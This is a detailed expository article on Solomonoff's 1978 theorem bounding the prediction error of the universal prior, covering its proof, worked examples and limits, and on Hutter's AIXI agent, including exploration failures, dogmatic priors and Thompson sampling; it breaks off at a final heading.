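# Solomonoff's 1978 convergence theorem for universal prediction and its use in AI theory

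## The prediction problem and Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1978 Ray Solomonoff published a proof about an idealised predictor that weights every possible computer program by its length. He showed that if a computable process generates the data, the predictor's total expected error stays below a fixed bound, however long the data run. AI theorists still use the predictor as a standard of ideal learning. Marcus Hutter based AIXI, an idealised agent, on it, and Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) lists six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use it to try to understand deep learning.

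### Predicting the next bit

A sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one bit at a time. Before each new bit, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1, using only the bits so far. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all of induction can be put in this form by writing all the relevant evidence as one very long string and predicting how it continues.

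No predictor does well on every sequence, because an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the next bit can always choose the less expected one. A claim of universal success must therefore restrict the source of the bits, and Solomonoff required that source to be computable. In 1936 Alan Turing had described an abstract machine that follows a finite list of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Each such machine amounts to one program. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any of the others when given the right instructions.

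A source of bits is a probability distribution over sequences. Write $\mu(x)$ for the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string $x$. The empty string has probability 1, and $\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x)$, because a sequence that starts with $x$ must continue with a 0 or a 1. If some program can calculate these values to any desired accuracy, $\mu$ is a computable measure. A fair coin is one example, with $\mu(x)=2^{-t}$ for every string of length $t$. Another is the measure that puts all its probability on the binary digits of π, which a program can print. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, combine these examples in a sequence with digits of π in the even positions and random bits in the odd ones. Solomonoff's predictor is not given this pattern, but the probability it assigns to the actual next bit approaches one half at odd positions and 1 at even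 ones.

There are only countably many programs, so the computable measures are a tiny fraction of all logically possible measures. As Sterkenburg points out in his doctoral thesis, they still include every hypothesis that anyone could specify well enough to calculate with. The mathematics cannot settle whether natural processes follow computable measures.

### The universal prior

The universal prior $M(x)$, also called algorithmic probability, is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with $x$ when each input bit is chosen by a fair coin toss. This machine, called the reference machine, reads its input tape in one direction, writes its output tape in one direction without erasing, and has a work tape for scratch calculations. Most random inputs produce rubbish or nothing, but some are programs that print something orderly.

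To calculate it, note that a particular input $p$, of length $|p|$ bits, comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$. Adding these probabilities over all inputs that yield $x$ would count some of them twice: if the input 0110 is enough to make the machine print $x$, then 01100 and 01101 do so too, and their probability is already part of the first. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, therefore admits an input only if removing its last bit would leave the machine short of printing $x$. Over those inputs,

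$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|}.$$

A real universal machine has infinitely many such inputs for every string, but suppose that only two exist for 010101. One has 5 bits and makes the machine print alternating 0s and 1s forever. The other has 7 bits and makes it print 010101 followed by endless 1s. Then $M(010101)=1/32+1/128=5/128$. The shorter input contributes four times as much as the longer one because each extra bit halves the weight.

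The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who reached the idea independently and published it in 1965. A million zeros have low complexity because a few instructions can print them. A million coin tosses almost always need a program about a million bits long, and Kolmogorov used this need for a program about as long as the string to define randomness. The shortest program for $x$ is the largest single term in the sum for $M(x)$, so strings of low complexity get high probability. The other terms also contribute, and Sterkenburg notes that the complexity and the logarithm of the prior are not quite equal, even up to a constant.

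Prediction needs no further machinery. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is

$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

which is the share of the random inputs leading to $x$ that go on to print a 1. This is Solomonoff induction. In the small example, the alternating program continues with 0 and the other with 1, so the forecast is 4/5 for 0 and 1/5 for 1. If a 1 then arrives, the alternating program drops out and the 7-bit program carries all the weight. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the same result, with programs as the hypotheses and $2^{-|p|}$ as their initial weights.

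### Programs that stop printing

The example so far leaves out programs that print some output and then run forever without printing anything more. If a third 7-bit input makes the machine do this after printing 010101, $M(010101)$ rises to 6/128. The sums for the two continuations don't include this input and stay at 4/128 and 1/128, so together they account for only five sixths of $M(010101)$.

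On a universal machine this happens at every string, because for every $x$ some program prints $x$ and then falls silent. So $M(x0)+M(x1)$ is always less than $M(x)$, and $M$ is a semimeasure and not a measure in the proper sense. Solomonoff repaired the leak by sharing out the missing probability at each step in proportion to what the two continuations already have. The normalised prior $P$ starts at 1 for the empty string and then follows

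$$P(x1)=P(x)\,\frac{M(x1)}{M(x0)+M(x1)},$$

with the matching formula for 0. The forecasts in the example go back to 4/5 and 1/5.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's who put the theory on a rigorous footing, preferred to leave $M$ unnormalised, and Solomonoff had a long technical argument about this with him and the logician Robert Solovay. Programs can approximate $M$ steadily from below, but the normalised version lacks this property. Gács and Vitányi also report that Solovay proved, in about 1992, that every normalisation changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff replied in a 2008 paper. According to its summary in Solomonoff, *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, if a source of complexity $k$ generates the data, the probabilities of getting no next symbol add up, over the whole sequence, to an expected total of at most $k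 \ln 2$. So on data from a computable source, the probability of getting no next symbol shrinks towards zero. That seems a good enough answer for prediction, where Gács and Vitányi see no strong reason to insist on approximation from below.

### Why no program can compute the predictor

We can approximate $M(x)$ by running all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding an input's weight to a running total whenever it prints $x$. The total never falls, and in the limit it reaches $M(x)$, but we can't generally know how much is still to be added. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print on the next step or never, and Turing proved that no general procedure can decide such questions. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a lecture published in 2003, Solomonoff compared the case with √2, which is irrational but can be approximated. He noted that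 an approximation to √2 comes with a known limit on its error, while an approximation to the universal prior never does.

The forecasts are harder to approximate than the prior. Each forecast is a ratio of two totals that rise during the calculation, so its estimate can go up and down many times before settling, and no finite amount of calculation can show that it has settled.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had in effect shown in 1963 that no cleverer construction could avoid these problems. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for finding a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam took the programme's goal to be a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He required such a machine to eventually detect any computable pattern and to make forecasts that are themselves computable. Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility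 of a Universal Learning Machine* gives a simplified proof that these two conditions conflict.

For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which its total squared error after $n$ steps is at least $n/4$. Each bit of the sequence is one to which the predictor, given the earlier bits, assigns probability at most one half. Such a bit always exists because the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one. The sequence is computable because a short addition to the predictor's program generates it. Since the predictor never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step.

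The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability of a 1 at $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ bits. Its first forecast is one half, and if we break ties by choosing 0, the first bit is 0. The forecast for 1 then falls to 1/3, so the next bit is 1. That brings the forecast back to one half, and the next bit is 0. Putnam's recipe continues 010101 forever, and Laplace's rule never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

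Solomonoff's predictor meets the first condition and fails the second. One can define a sequence that always goes against its forecasts, but no program can generate that sequence. If a program could, the source would be computable and the predictor would have to converge on it. Any predictor with the universal guarantee must therefore be incomputable.

Putnam thought that ordinary scientific method escapes the dilemma, because scientists accept the first listed hypothesis that fits the data so far and move down the list when it fails. Sterkenburg, following the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this works for every computable pattern only if the list contains every computable hypothesis, and no program can produce such a list. A Bayesian given the same list does equally well.

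Solomonoff called incomputability a feature. He argued that in practice we want to know how well an approximation predicts, and we can test that on data without knowing how far the approximation is from the ideal. Sterkenburg gives a good reason not to read too much into this. Anyone using an approximation has to eventually stop calculating and make a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make that decision, then computation could never have reached the ideal. Approximations may still predict well on many kinds of data, but none of them has the ideal's guarantee.

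### From the 1964 papers to the 1978 proof

The theory took eighteen years to reach this form. Solomonoff set out the basic idea in a technical report in February 1960, which he revised that November. A sequence whose shortest binary description has $N$ digits gets probability $2^{-N}$. He added that if there are several ways to describe a sequence, "each of these methods should be given some weight" (quoted in Grace Solomonoff, 2026, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*). There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, so giving each of them weight $2^{-n}$ makes the total over all lengths infinite. Solomonoff dealt with this in the report by using an ad hoc correction factor.

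Solomonoff followed with two long papers in 1964. The first described four models of induction, one of them close to the modern universal prior, and offered "strong heuristic arguments" that three of the four were equivalent. Solomonoff wrote in the abstract, "Few rigorous results are presented." Another of the four models was a weighted average over all computable ways of assigning probabilities. Solomonoff already saw that this average is not computable and so cannot be one of its own components. The second paper applied the models to examples. For tosses of a possibly biased coin, they led to Laplace's rule of succession, which was encouraging but was not evidence that the method would work on sources in general.

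Levin supplied the missing framework in work published with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970. He had learned of Solomonoff's papers from Kolmogorov and, according to Gács and Vitányi, found their informality hard to digest. His framework includes the one-way machine, the semimeasure, and dominance, the property on which the later proofs depend. Dominance means that, for each computable measure, $M$ gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the measure gives it. A universal machine can imitate any other machine $T$ after reading some fixed string of $r$ bits, so on random input it prints any given string with at least $2^{-r}$ times the probability that $T$ does. Dominance follows because, for every computable measure, some machine turns coin tosses into sequences with that distribution.

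Many writers present the universal prior as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the prior predicts well. One can define the same family of priors as weighted averages over semimeasures, without mentioning program length, and the guarantee of success comes from dominance under either description. He seems right about the proof, though short programs still get larger weights when fair coin flips determine the program's bits.

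In the 1960s, Solomonoff had no proof that the forecasts were good. A status report from the spring of 1967 said that his methods give the correct probabilities on long enough sequences. But he said in his 2003 lecture that he had settled on a standard of success and could not at first prove that the universal prior met it. The standard was that on a long sequence from a probabilistic program, the predictor's probabilities should come very close to the program's own.

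In 1968 a journal asked Solomonoff to review a paper on inductive inference by David Willis. He already knew the ideas in it but still needed about six months to understand it properly. Willis had defined Solomonoff's system exactly and proved that the average ratio between the true probability and the estimated one approaches 1 as the data grow. Solomonoff thought this too weak to persuade anybody, because individual ratios could still be very large or very small, so any single forecast might be badly wrong. He strengthened the result by showing that if the difference between the true and estimated probability is squared at each bit, the expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence stays below a constant.

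He recommended that the journal publish Willis's paper without changes. The other two referees had already rejected it because they thought it added little to Solomonoff's own work, and it appeared elsewhere two years later. In *Inductive Inference Theory*, Solomonoff (1975) reviewed results on the "general adequacy" of what he by then called the system of Solomonoff and Willis. His stronger result was not published in full until July 1978, when *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* published "Complexity-Based Induction Systems: Comparisons and Convergence Theorems". In the abstract, he credited Levin with the dominance inequality for the unnormalised prior and added that the version for the normalised prior, which he used for prediction, follows directly from Willis's work.

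## The 1978 theorem, its proof and its limits

The theorem compares two forecasters on the same bits. One knows the source $\mu$ and uses its true probabilities. The other knows nothing about the source and uses the normalised universal prior $P$. By dominance, each computable measure $\mu$ has a constant $c>0$ such that $P(x)\ge c\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. From this, Solomonoff (1978), in *Complexity-Based Induction Systems*, derived the bound

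$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\big(P(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;-\tfrac12\ln c .$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$, and $\mathbf{E}_\mu$ for the average over the sequences $\mu$ might produce, weighted by their probability. The right-hand side is positive because $c$ is below 1, and it does not depend on the length of the data.

The theorem covers random sources as well as fixed computable sequences. It limits only the distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities, so it doesn't promise correct guesses of fair coin tosses, which nobody can predict. But a predictor that kept forecasting patterns in the tosses would break the bound.

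If we write $c$ as $2^{-k}$, the bound is about $0.35k$. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff put $k$ at roughly the Kolmogorov complexity of the source. For a source with $k=100$, the total squared error is at most 34.7. Over a million bits, the average squared error is then at most 0.000035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.006.

### The proof

The proof has three steps, which Hutter (1999) sets out in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The first takes logarithms of the dominance inequality, which gives $\ln\big(\mu(x)/P(x)\big)\le\ln(1/c)$ for every string $x$. The average of the left-hand side over strings of length $n$ is the relative entropy of the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one is from the other. This entropy therefore never exceeds $\ln(1/c)$, however large $n$ is.

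Next comes the chain rule. The probability of a string is the product of its next-bit probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum with one term per bit. Let $y$ be the true probability of a 1 at step $t$ and $z$ the forecast. The relative entropy at that step is

$$h_t=y\ln\frac{y}{z}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z},$$

and the expected values of $h_1,\dots,h_n$ add up to the relative entropy for the whole string. No $h_t$ is negative, so all the steps together have to share a budget of $\ln(1/c)$.

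The last step is the inequality $2(y-z)^2\le h_t$. Both sides are zero when $z=y$. The derivative of $h_t-2(y-z)^2$ with respect to $z$ is

$$(z-y)\left(\frac{1}{z(1-z)}-4\right),$$

and the second bracket is never negative because $z(1-z)$ is at most 1/4. So the difference can only grow as $z$ moves away from $y$ in either direction. Adding up over the steps, twice the expected total squared error is at most $\ln(1/c)$, which is the theorem.

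The proof uses computability only to guarantee that $c$ exists. Solomonoff later stated the result for any two measures, with a $c$ that may shrink as the strings get longer. For example, Laplace's rule of succession gives each string of $n$ tosses at least $1/(n+1)$ times the probability that a coin of any fixed bias gives it, so its expected total squared error is at most $\tfrac12\ln(n+1)$, which is only about 6.9 after a million tosses. The rule is easy to calculate by hand, but this guarantee covers only tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

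### A worked example

Suppose a predictor considers two hypotheses, "always 1" with weight 1/8 and a fair coin with weight 7/8. It first assigns a 1 the probability $1/8+7/16$, or 0.56. If the source prints only 1s, this probability rises to 0.77 after three of them and 0.997 after ten. The squared errors add up to about 0.53 over the infinite run. Here $c$ is 1/8, so the bound is $\tfrac12\ln 8$, or 1.04.

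If the source is the coin, $c$ is 7/8 and the bound falls to 0.067. The predictor then errs only until the first 0, which rules out "always 1" and makes every later forecast exactly right. The expected total is about 0.047. If the coin happened to start with ten 1s, the predictor would give an eleventh a probability close to 1. That would be a bad mistake, but it happens in less than one in a thousand runs.

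### Gambling and entropy

In the 1978 paper, Solomonoff also compared $P$ with $b^*$, a measure developed by Thomas Cover, who had written a Stanford report on universal gambling schemes in 1974. A gambler can use any forecaster at even odds by splitting all his capital between 0 and 1 in proportion to the forecast. If he starts with \$1 and uses $P$, he has $2^nP(x)$ dollars after the string $x$ of length $n$. By dominance, this is at least $c$ times what he would have had by betting with the true probabilities. In the example, ten 1s in a row turn \$1 into about \$129, while someone certain of "always 1" would have \$1,024. Solomonoff found $P$ better than $b^*$ both for gambling and in squared error.

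Solomonoff also compared his work with that of Gregory Chaitin, who had independently defined complexity as program length. Solomonoff defined the entropy of a string as $H^*(x)=-\log_2P(x)$. The entropy of $x$ followed by $y$ is then exactly the entropy of $x$ plus the entropy of $y$ given $x$, because the probabilities multiply. Under Chaitin's definition, this equation has an error term that does not vanish.

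### Later extensions

Peter Gács proved the theorem for the unnormalised prior $M$. Normalising only raises the probabilities, so $M$ has a smaller $c$ and a looser bound. Solomonoff had chosen his normalisation to make the difference as large as possible, so he thought the errors of $P$ could shrink much faster.

Hutter (2001), in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, extended the theorem to any finite alphabet. He grouped the letters into those that the predictor overrates and those that it underrates, so that the two-symbol inequality could be applied. Coding the letters as bits isn't enough, because a forecaster of letters must predict a whole block of bits before seeing any of them. Hutter also replaced the universal prior with a weighted average over any countable set of sources. The bound on the sum over all letters is then $\ln(1/w)$, where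 $w$ is the weight of the true source.

The 1978 bound does not settle how many wrong guesses a forecaster will make, which matters more to someone who has to name the next bit. Hutter pointed out that the chance of an error might fall like $1/n^2$ for a forecaster who knows the source and like $1/n$ for the universal one. The universal forecaster would then make infinitely many errors on average, compared with finitely many for the one who knows the source, without violating the bound on squares.

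Hutter's own bounds rule this out. Let $E$ be the expected number of errors made by a predictor that knows the source and always guesses the more likely symbol. The universal predictor, also guessing the symbol it assigns the higher probability, makes at most $H+\sqrt{4EH+H^2}$ more errors in expectation, where $H$ is at most $\ln(1/c)$. With $k=100$ and $E$ at 10,000, the excess is at most about 1,740 errors, or 17%. When $E$ reaches a million, it is below 2%. A simpler argument works for a fixed computable sequence. Each wrong guess at least halves $P(x)$, which cannot fall below $2^{-k}$, so the predictor makes at most $k$ wrong guesses.

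These guarantees can take many rounds to become useful. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives a betting example in which a dealer throws a die with four sides of one colour and two of another. Each round costs \$3, and a correct guess pays \$5. Someone who knows the die earns 33 cents a round on average. The universal predictor's expected profit is guaranteed to be positive only after about 229 rounds for each bit of the source's complexity, plus a constant.

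Another guarantee needs no assumption about the source. A forecaster's log loss on each bit is $-\log_2$ of the probability he gave to the bit that occurred, so a forecast of one half gives a loss of one bit and a confident mistake gives a large loss. Over a whole string $x$, the losses add up to $-\log_2P(x)$. If a computable predictor has dominance constant $2^{-k}$, the universal predictor's total loss on every string is at most $k$ bits more than that predictor's. The proof applies dominance once and needs no averaging.

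Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction: we can't show that the method will succeed, but perhaps we can show that it succeeds if any method does. This is a gain, since nature may not be computable even if our methods are. But the guarantee covers only total loss. Sterkenburg notes that on some sequences, a computable predictor's forecasts converge to the right bits while those of a weighted average over such predictors do not.

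### How fast the errors shrink

Solomonoff said in his 2003 lecture that the errors on individual bits had to approach zero faster than $1/n$. The bound does not quite imply this. Suppose the squared error is $1/j^2$ at step $2^j$, for $j=1,2,3,\ldots$, and zero at every other step. The squared errors sum to about 1.64, but at step 1,024 the squared error is 0.01, about ten times $1/n$, and the ratio keeps growing at later powers of two. A finite total rules out only squared errors that stay above some fixed multiple of $1/n$ from some step onwards. Solomonoff's claim would hold if the errors never rose again after falling.

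Counting the large misses is safer, and Hutter and Muchnik (2006) do this in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. With $k=100$, the expected number of forecasts that miss by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500. They also proved that the total error is much larger than average for only a few sequences. The chance that the total squared error exceeds $\ln(1/c)$ by 20 or more is below 1 in 20,000.

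But the large errors can come at any time. A short program can print $10^{100}$ zeros and then switch to ones, and at the switch the predictor will give almost all its probability to another zero. Solomonoff discussed a similar case, in which a system answers algebra questions until its errors are small and then gets questions about linguistics. A source that can answer both kinds has a longer description, so $k$ is larger and the bound allows more errors. Someone who has seen only the algebra can't tell which $k$ applies.

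The theorem also constrains forecasts of small probabilities only weakly, because errors in them add little to the squared error. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that prints a 1 at step $n$ with probability $\tfrac12n^{-3}$. With probability 0.45, it prints only zeros. The universal prior's forecast for a 1 then goes to zero, but so slowly that its ratio to the true probability grows without limit. Gács proved that the ratio tends to 1 for the bits that actually occur.

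All these results hold on average or with probability 1, so there may be individual sequences on which the forecasts fail. Hutter and Muchnik showed that such a sequence need not look abnormal in any way that a program could detect. They constructed a universal prior and a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for a fair coin, and that prior's forecasts do not converge to one half on this sequence.

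Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, explains the idea simply. A sequence can be read as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be a number whose digits are random and which a program can approximate from below, such as the probability that a universal machine halts on random input. Suppose a forecaster spreads its probability evenly over the numbers below $\alpha$ and gives none to those above. When it predicts the digits of $\alpha$, it gives probability 1 to every 0, because a 1 there would make the number larger than $\alpha$. The right probability is one half, since the digits are random. A mixture that gives this forecaster nearly all the weight and an ordinary universal prior the rest is also a universal prior, and it keeps making the same mistake.

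Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal prior has such a sequence, and Lattimore and Hutter later extended the result to a wide class of them. Milovanov instead forecasts with the single explanation that scores best on the data so far, under a score that penalises complexity. This method converges on every random sequence, but his bound on its expected total error is of order $K\,2^{1.5K}$ for a source of complexity $K$, while Solomonoff's bound is of order $K$. For prediction, convergence on every random sequence does not seem worth the much larger bound, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing $\alpha$.

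### The choice of reference machine

A more serious limit is that $c$ depends on the reference machine. If one universal machine needs $r$ bits of instructions to imitate another, changing machines changes $k$ by at most about $r$. But $r$ has no upper limit. If "always 1" had weight $2^{-1000}$ instead of 1/8 in the worked example, the predictor would give each of the first thousand or so 1s a probability of about 1/2. It would accumulate a total squared error of about 250, within its bound of 347. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

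In the 2003 lecture, Solomonoff called the choice of machine a "Necessary Feature" because it is where prior knowledge enters. Someone who expects certain functions to be useful can add them to the machine's instruction set, which shortens the programs that use them and reduces the error. If the additions are irrelevant, the forecasts still converge, but slowly. He called it a "half truth" that one universal distribution will do for all problems, because it will work poorly for most of them. His answer to philosophers who want a prior with no information in it was that he could do as little without prior information as he could without food, water or air.

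This is a sensible account of how to use the predictor, but it means that the quality of the forecasts on any realistic amount of data depends on knowledge that the theorem doesn't supply. Sterkenburg observes that an argument for one particular machine looks much like an argument for one particular set of assumptions about the data, which other learning methods also need. We also can't count on the differences disappearing with more data, since different computable approximations do not always converge, as Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.

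### The dispute over Occam's razor

Some writers have used the theorem to justify Occam's razor. Sterkenburg sets out their argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016). The universal prior gives more probability to simpler continuations of the data, and Solomonoff proved that forecasts from this prior are reliable. They conclude that a preference for simplicity generally leads to the truth.

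The proof supports Sterkenburg's objection that convergence follows from dominance, because any positive weight for the true source is enough. In the worked example, "always 1" had weight 1/8, and the result would have been the same if we had picked that number at random instead of basing it on the hypothesis's simplicity. If the reference machine's input comes from a suitable biased coin instead of a fair one, a long program can outweigh a short one, but the family of universal priors is exactly the same. On his reading, the predictor works because of the assumption that the source is computable, and calling this assumption "simplicity" adds nothing.

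There is still a case for favouring simple hypotheses. Some order of preference is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights have to add up to at most 1. No more than eight hypotheses can have a weight of 1/8 or above, and all but finitely many must have tiny ones. Ranking sources by program length gives the smallest error bounds to those with short programs, so the predictor learns quickly if the world is simple in that sense, but the theorem gives no reason to think that it is. Someone who preferred a different order could build a reference machine on which their favourite hypotheses had the shortest programs, and Solomonoff's proof would apply to that machine too. Mingard and colleagues (2023) review the dispute in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* and regard it as unsettled.

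## AIXI and the attempts to approximate universal prediction

Sometimes a good forecast is enough to make a good decision. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of someone who chooses each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella brings a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses bring no loss in the sun and a loss of 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the probability of rain is above 1/8. The choice doesn't affect the weather, so the person can treat each day separately and learns the same from it either way.

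In chess, each move changes the positions that come later, so a player has to plan ahead. A learner also has to consider what it could learn from each move. From 2000 on, Hutter combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to cover such cases, and called the resulting agent AIXI.

### The formula

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its environment is an unknown program that reads the actions and prints the observations and rewards. AIXI picks

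$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_tr_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,a_{1:m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum on the far right is the universal prior with actions added. It runs over the programs $p$ that make the reference machine $U$ print the observations and rewards $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1,\ldots,a_m$. The steps before $t$ have already happened, so programs that contradict the observations and rewards from those steps contribute nothing, while the others keep their weights of $2^{-|p|}$.

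The bracketed term is the total reward from now until the horizon $m$, the last step whose reward counts. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the responses the environment might give, and each max picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees each response before it acts again. With two actions and two possible responses, a plan of ten steps has to cover about a million futures.

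Many versions of AIXI replace the fixed horizon with discounting, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with time. If the factor falls by 1% per step, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight and form the agent's effective horizon. Versions also differ in how they treat programs that stop producing output. Hutter's formula counts only programs that keep printing until the horizon, so it ignores the rewards from a program that gives high rewards and then stops. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that another definition, which counts each reward as it arrives, correctly maximises expected reward and is easier to approximate.

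According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This optimality is true by definition and does not guarantee anything about AIXI's performance in any particular environment.

### What carries over from the 1978 theorem

A policy is a rule that turns each history into an action. Once we fix the policy, the agent and its environment together produce a single stream of data, and predicting that stream is the same problem Solomonoff studied. If the true environment has weight $w$, dominance holds with $w$ in place of $c$, so the 1978 proof still works.

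Planning also requires forecasts of distant rewards, but the 1978 theorem covers only the next symbol. Leike uses a stronger convergence theorem, which covers the whole future and also follows from dominance. He concludes that, with probability 1, the reward the agent expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true expected reward.

There is no similar guarantee for actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose it always pulls a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 and believes that another lever gives 0.3. If the other lever actually gives 0.9, the agent can predict its own rewards perfectly forever without learning that its belief is wrong.

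### Two doors

In one of Hutter's examples, an agent must choose between two doors on its first step and can never go back. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to a reward of 0. Suppose only two programs matter. A 10-bit program puts the good outcome behind the left door, and a 12-bit program puts it behind the right. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI's expected reward per step is 0.8 for the left door and 0.2 for the right, and it goes left.

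If the 12-bit program is the true one, AIXI never receives any reward, but it still predicts well. It gives probability 0.8 to a reward that doesn't come, and all its later forecasts are exactly right, so its total squared error is 0.64, within the 1978 bound of $\tfrac12\ln5$, or about 0.80. The lost reward, however, grows by one unit per step without limit.

A cleverer agent could not solve this problem either, because an agent gets evidence only by opening a door, and by then it is too late to use it. An agent that always goes right fails if the 10-bit program is the true one, and an agent that tosses a coin loses half the reward on average whichever program is true.

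### Why AIXI stops exploring

A fairer standard is asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if the gap between its expected future reward and the best that any policy could achieve from the same position shrinks to zero over time. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails this standard too.

In Leike's presentation of the proof, an environment offers a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one that leads to a long run of zero rewards before the agent can choose again. The run is always long enough to cover nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. Suppose AIXI took the risky action infinitely often. Each time, its true expected reward would be close to zero, and since its forecasts converge along its own path, it would eventually expect almost no reward. But AIXI gives this environment at least some fixed weight $w$, so it can always expect at least $w/2$ from the safe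 action. This is a contradiction, so after some step AIXI never takes the risky action.

Suppose that the true environment is identical up to that step, but that the risky action gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. AIXI receives the same data as before, so it keeps collecting 1/2, while the best policy gets 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It applies to every agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, so changing the prior weights would not remove it.

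### Dogmatic priors

A bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all. Leike and Hutter showed this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior then puts, say, 99% of its total weight on these copies.

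While the agent obeys, each environment and its copy predict the same data, so their relative weights stay the same. Deviating has an expected reward of at most 0.01 per step, because the copies give no reward after a deviation. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 per step from obeying. The new mixture is still a universal prior, and some reference machine produces it.

This change does almost no harm to a pure predictor. Every string keeps at least 1/100 of its former probability, so the bound on total squared error rises by only $\tfrac12\ln100$, or about 2.3. But it can permanently harm an agent. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, while random guessing gets half.

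We can't exclude such machines as unnatural just by requiring that they need only short programs to imitate an ordinary machine, because the dogmatic machine in this example needs at most 7 extra bits to do so. We could also require that the ordinary machine need only a short program to imitate them, but we would still have to choose which ordinary machine to compare them with.

In 2005 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". He also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that the same is true of every policy, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the others. Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior. That seems right, and later work has not overturned it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*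 (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals, still says objective guarantees of optimality are difficult to prove for such agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent but warns that a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever acting optimally.

### Repairing AIXI with more exploration

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes an agent explore more. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It then follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon before drawing again. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's performance and that of the best policy goes to zero in every environment in the mixture.

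The reason is easiest to see when the environments involve no chance. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards, the actual rewards are lower than predicted and that environment's weight falls. If it draws one that underestimates them, it may learn nothing from following that environment's policy. But it will eventually draw one close to the true environment, and the rewards will then be higher than the pessimistic environments predicted. In Orseau's example, environments in which the risky action is rewarded keep some weight until the agent tests them, so it goes on testing them.

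The extra exploration can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose there are 101 levers and 100 equally likely environments. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.99. In each environment, a different one of the other levers gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls lever 1 every time and gets 1 unit less than it would by always pulling the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one and gets about 50 units less.

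Asymptotic optimality also doesn't discourage an agent from entering traps. With the two doors, if the reward is behind the right one, Thompson sampling still goes left with probability 0.8. After that, no action could improve its position, so it counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike notes that an agent has to explore every trap to be asymptotically optimal, since any of them might contain a hidden reward. He gets a more useful result by assuming that the agent can recover from mistakes, with a loss that shrinks over time. Under some conditions on the discounting, the reward that Thompson sampling loses per step then goes to zero. This result applies to environments that allow recovery, but an agent can't determine from the data in advance that it is in one.

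### Universal prediction as a gold standard

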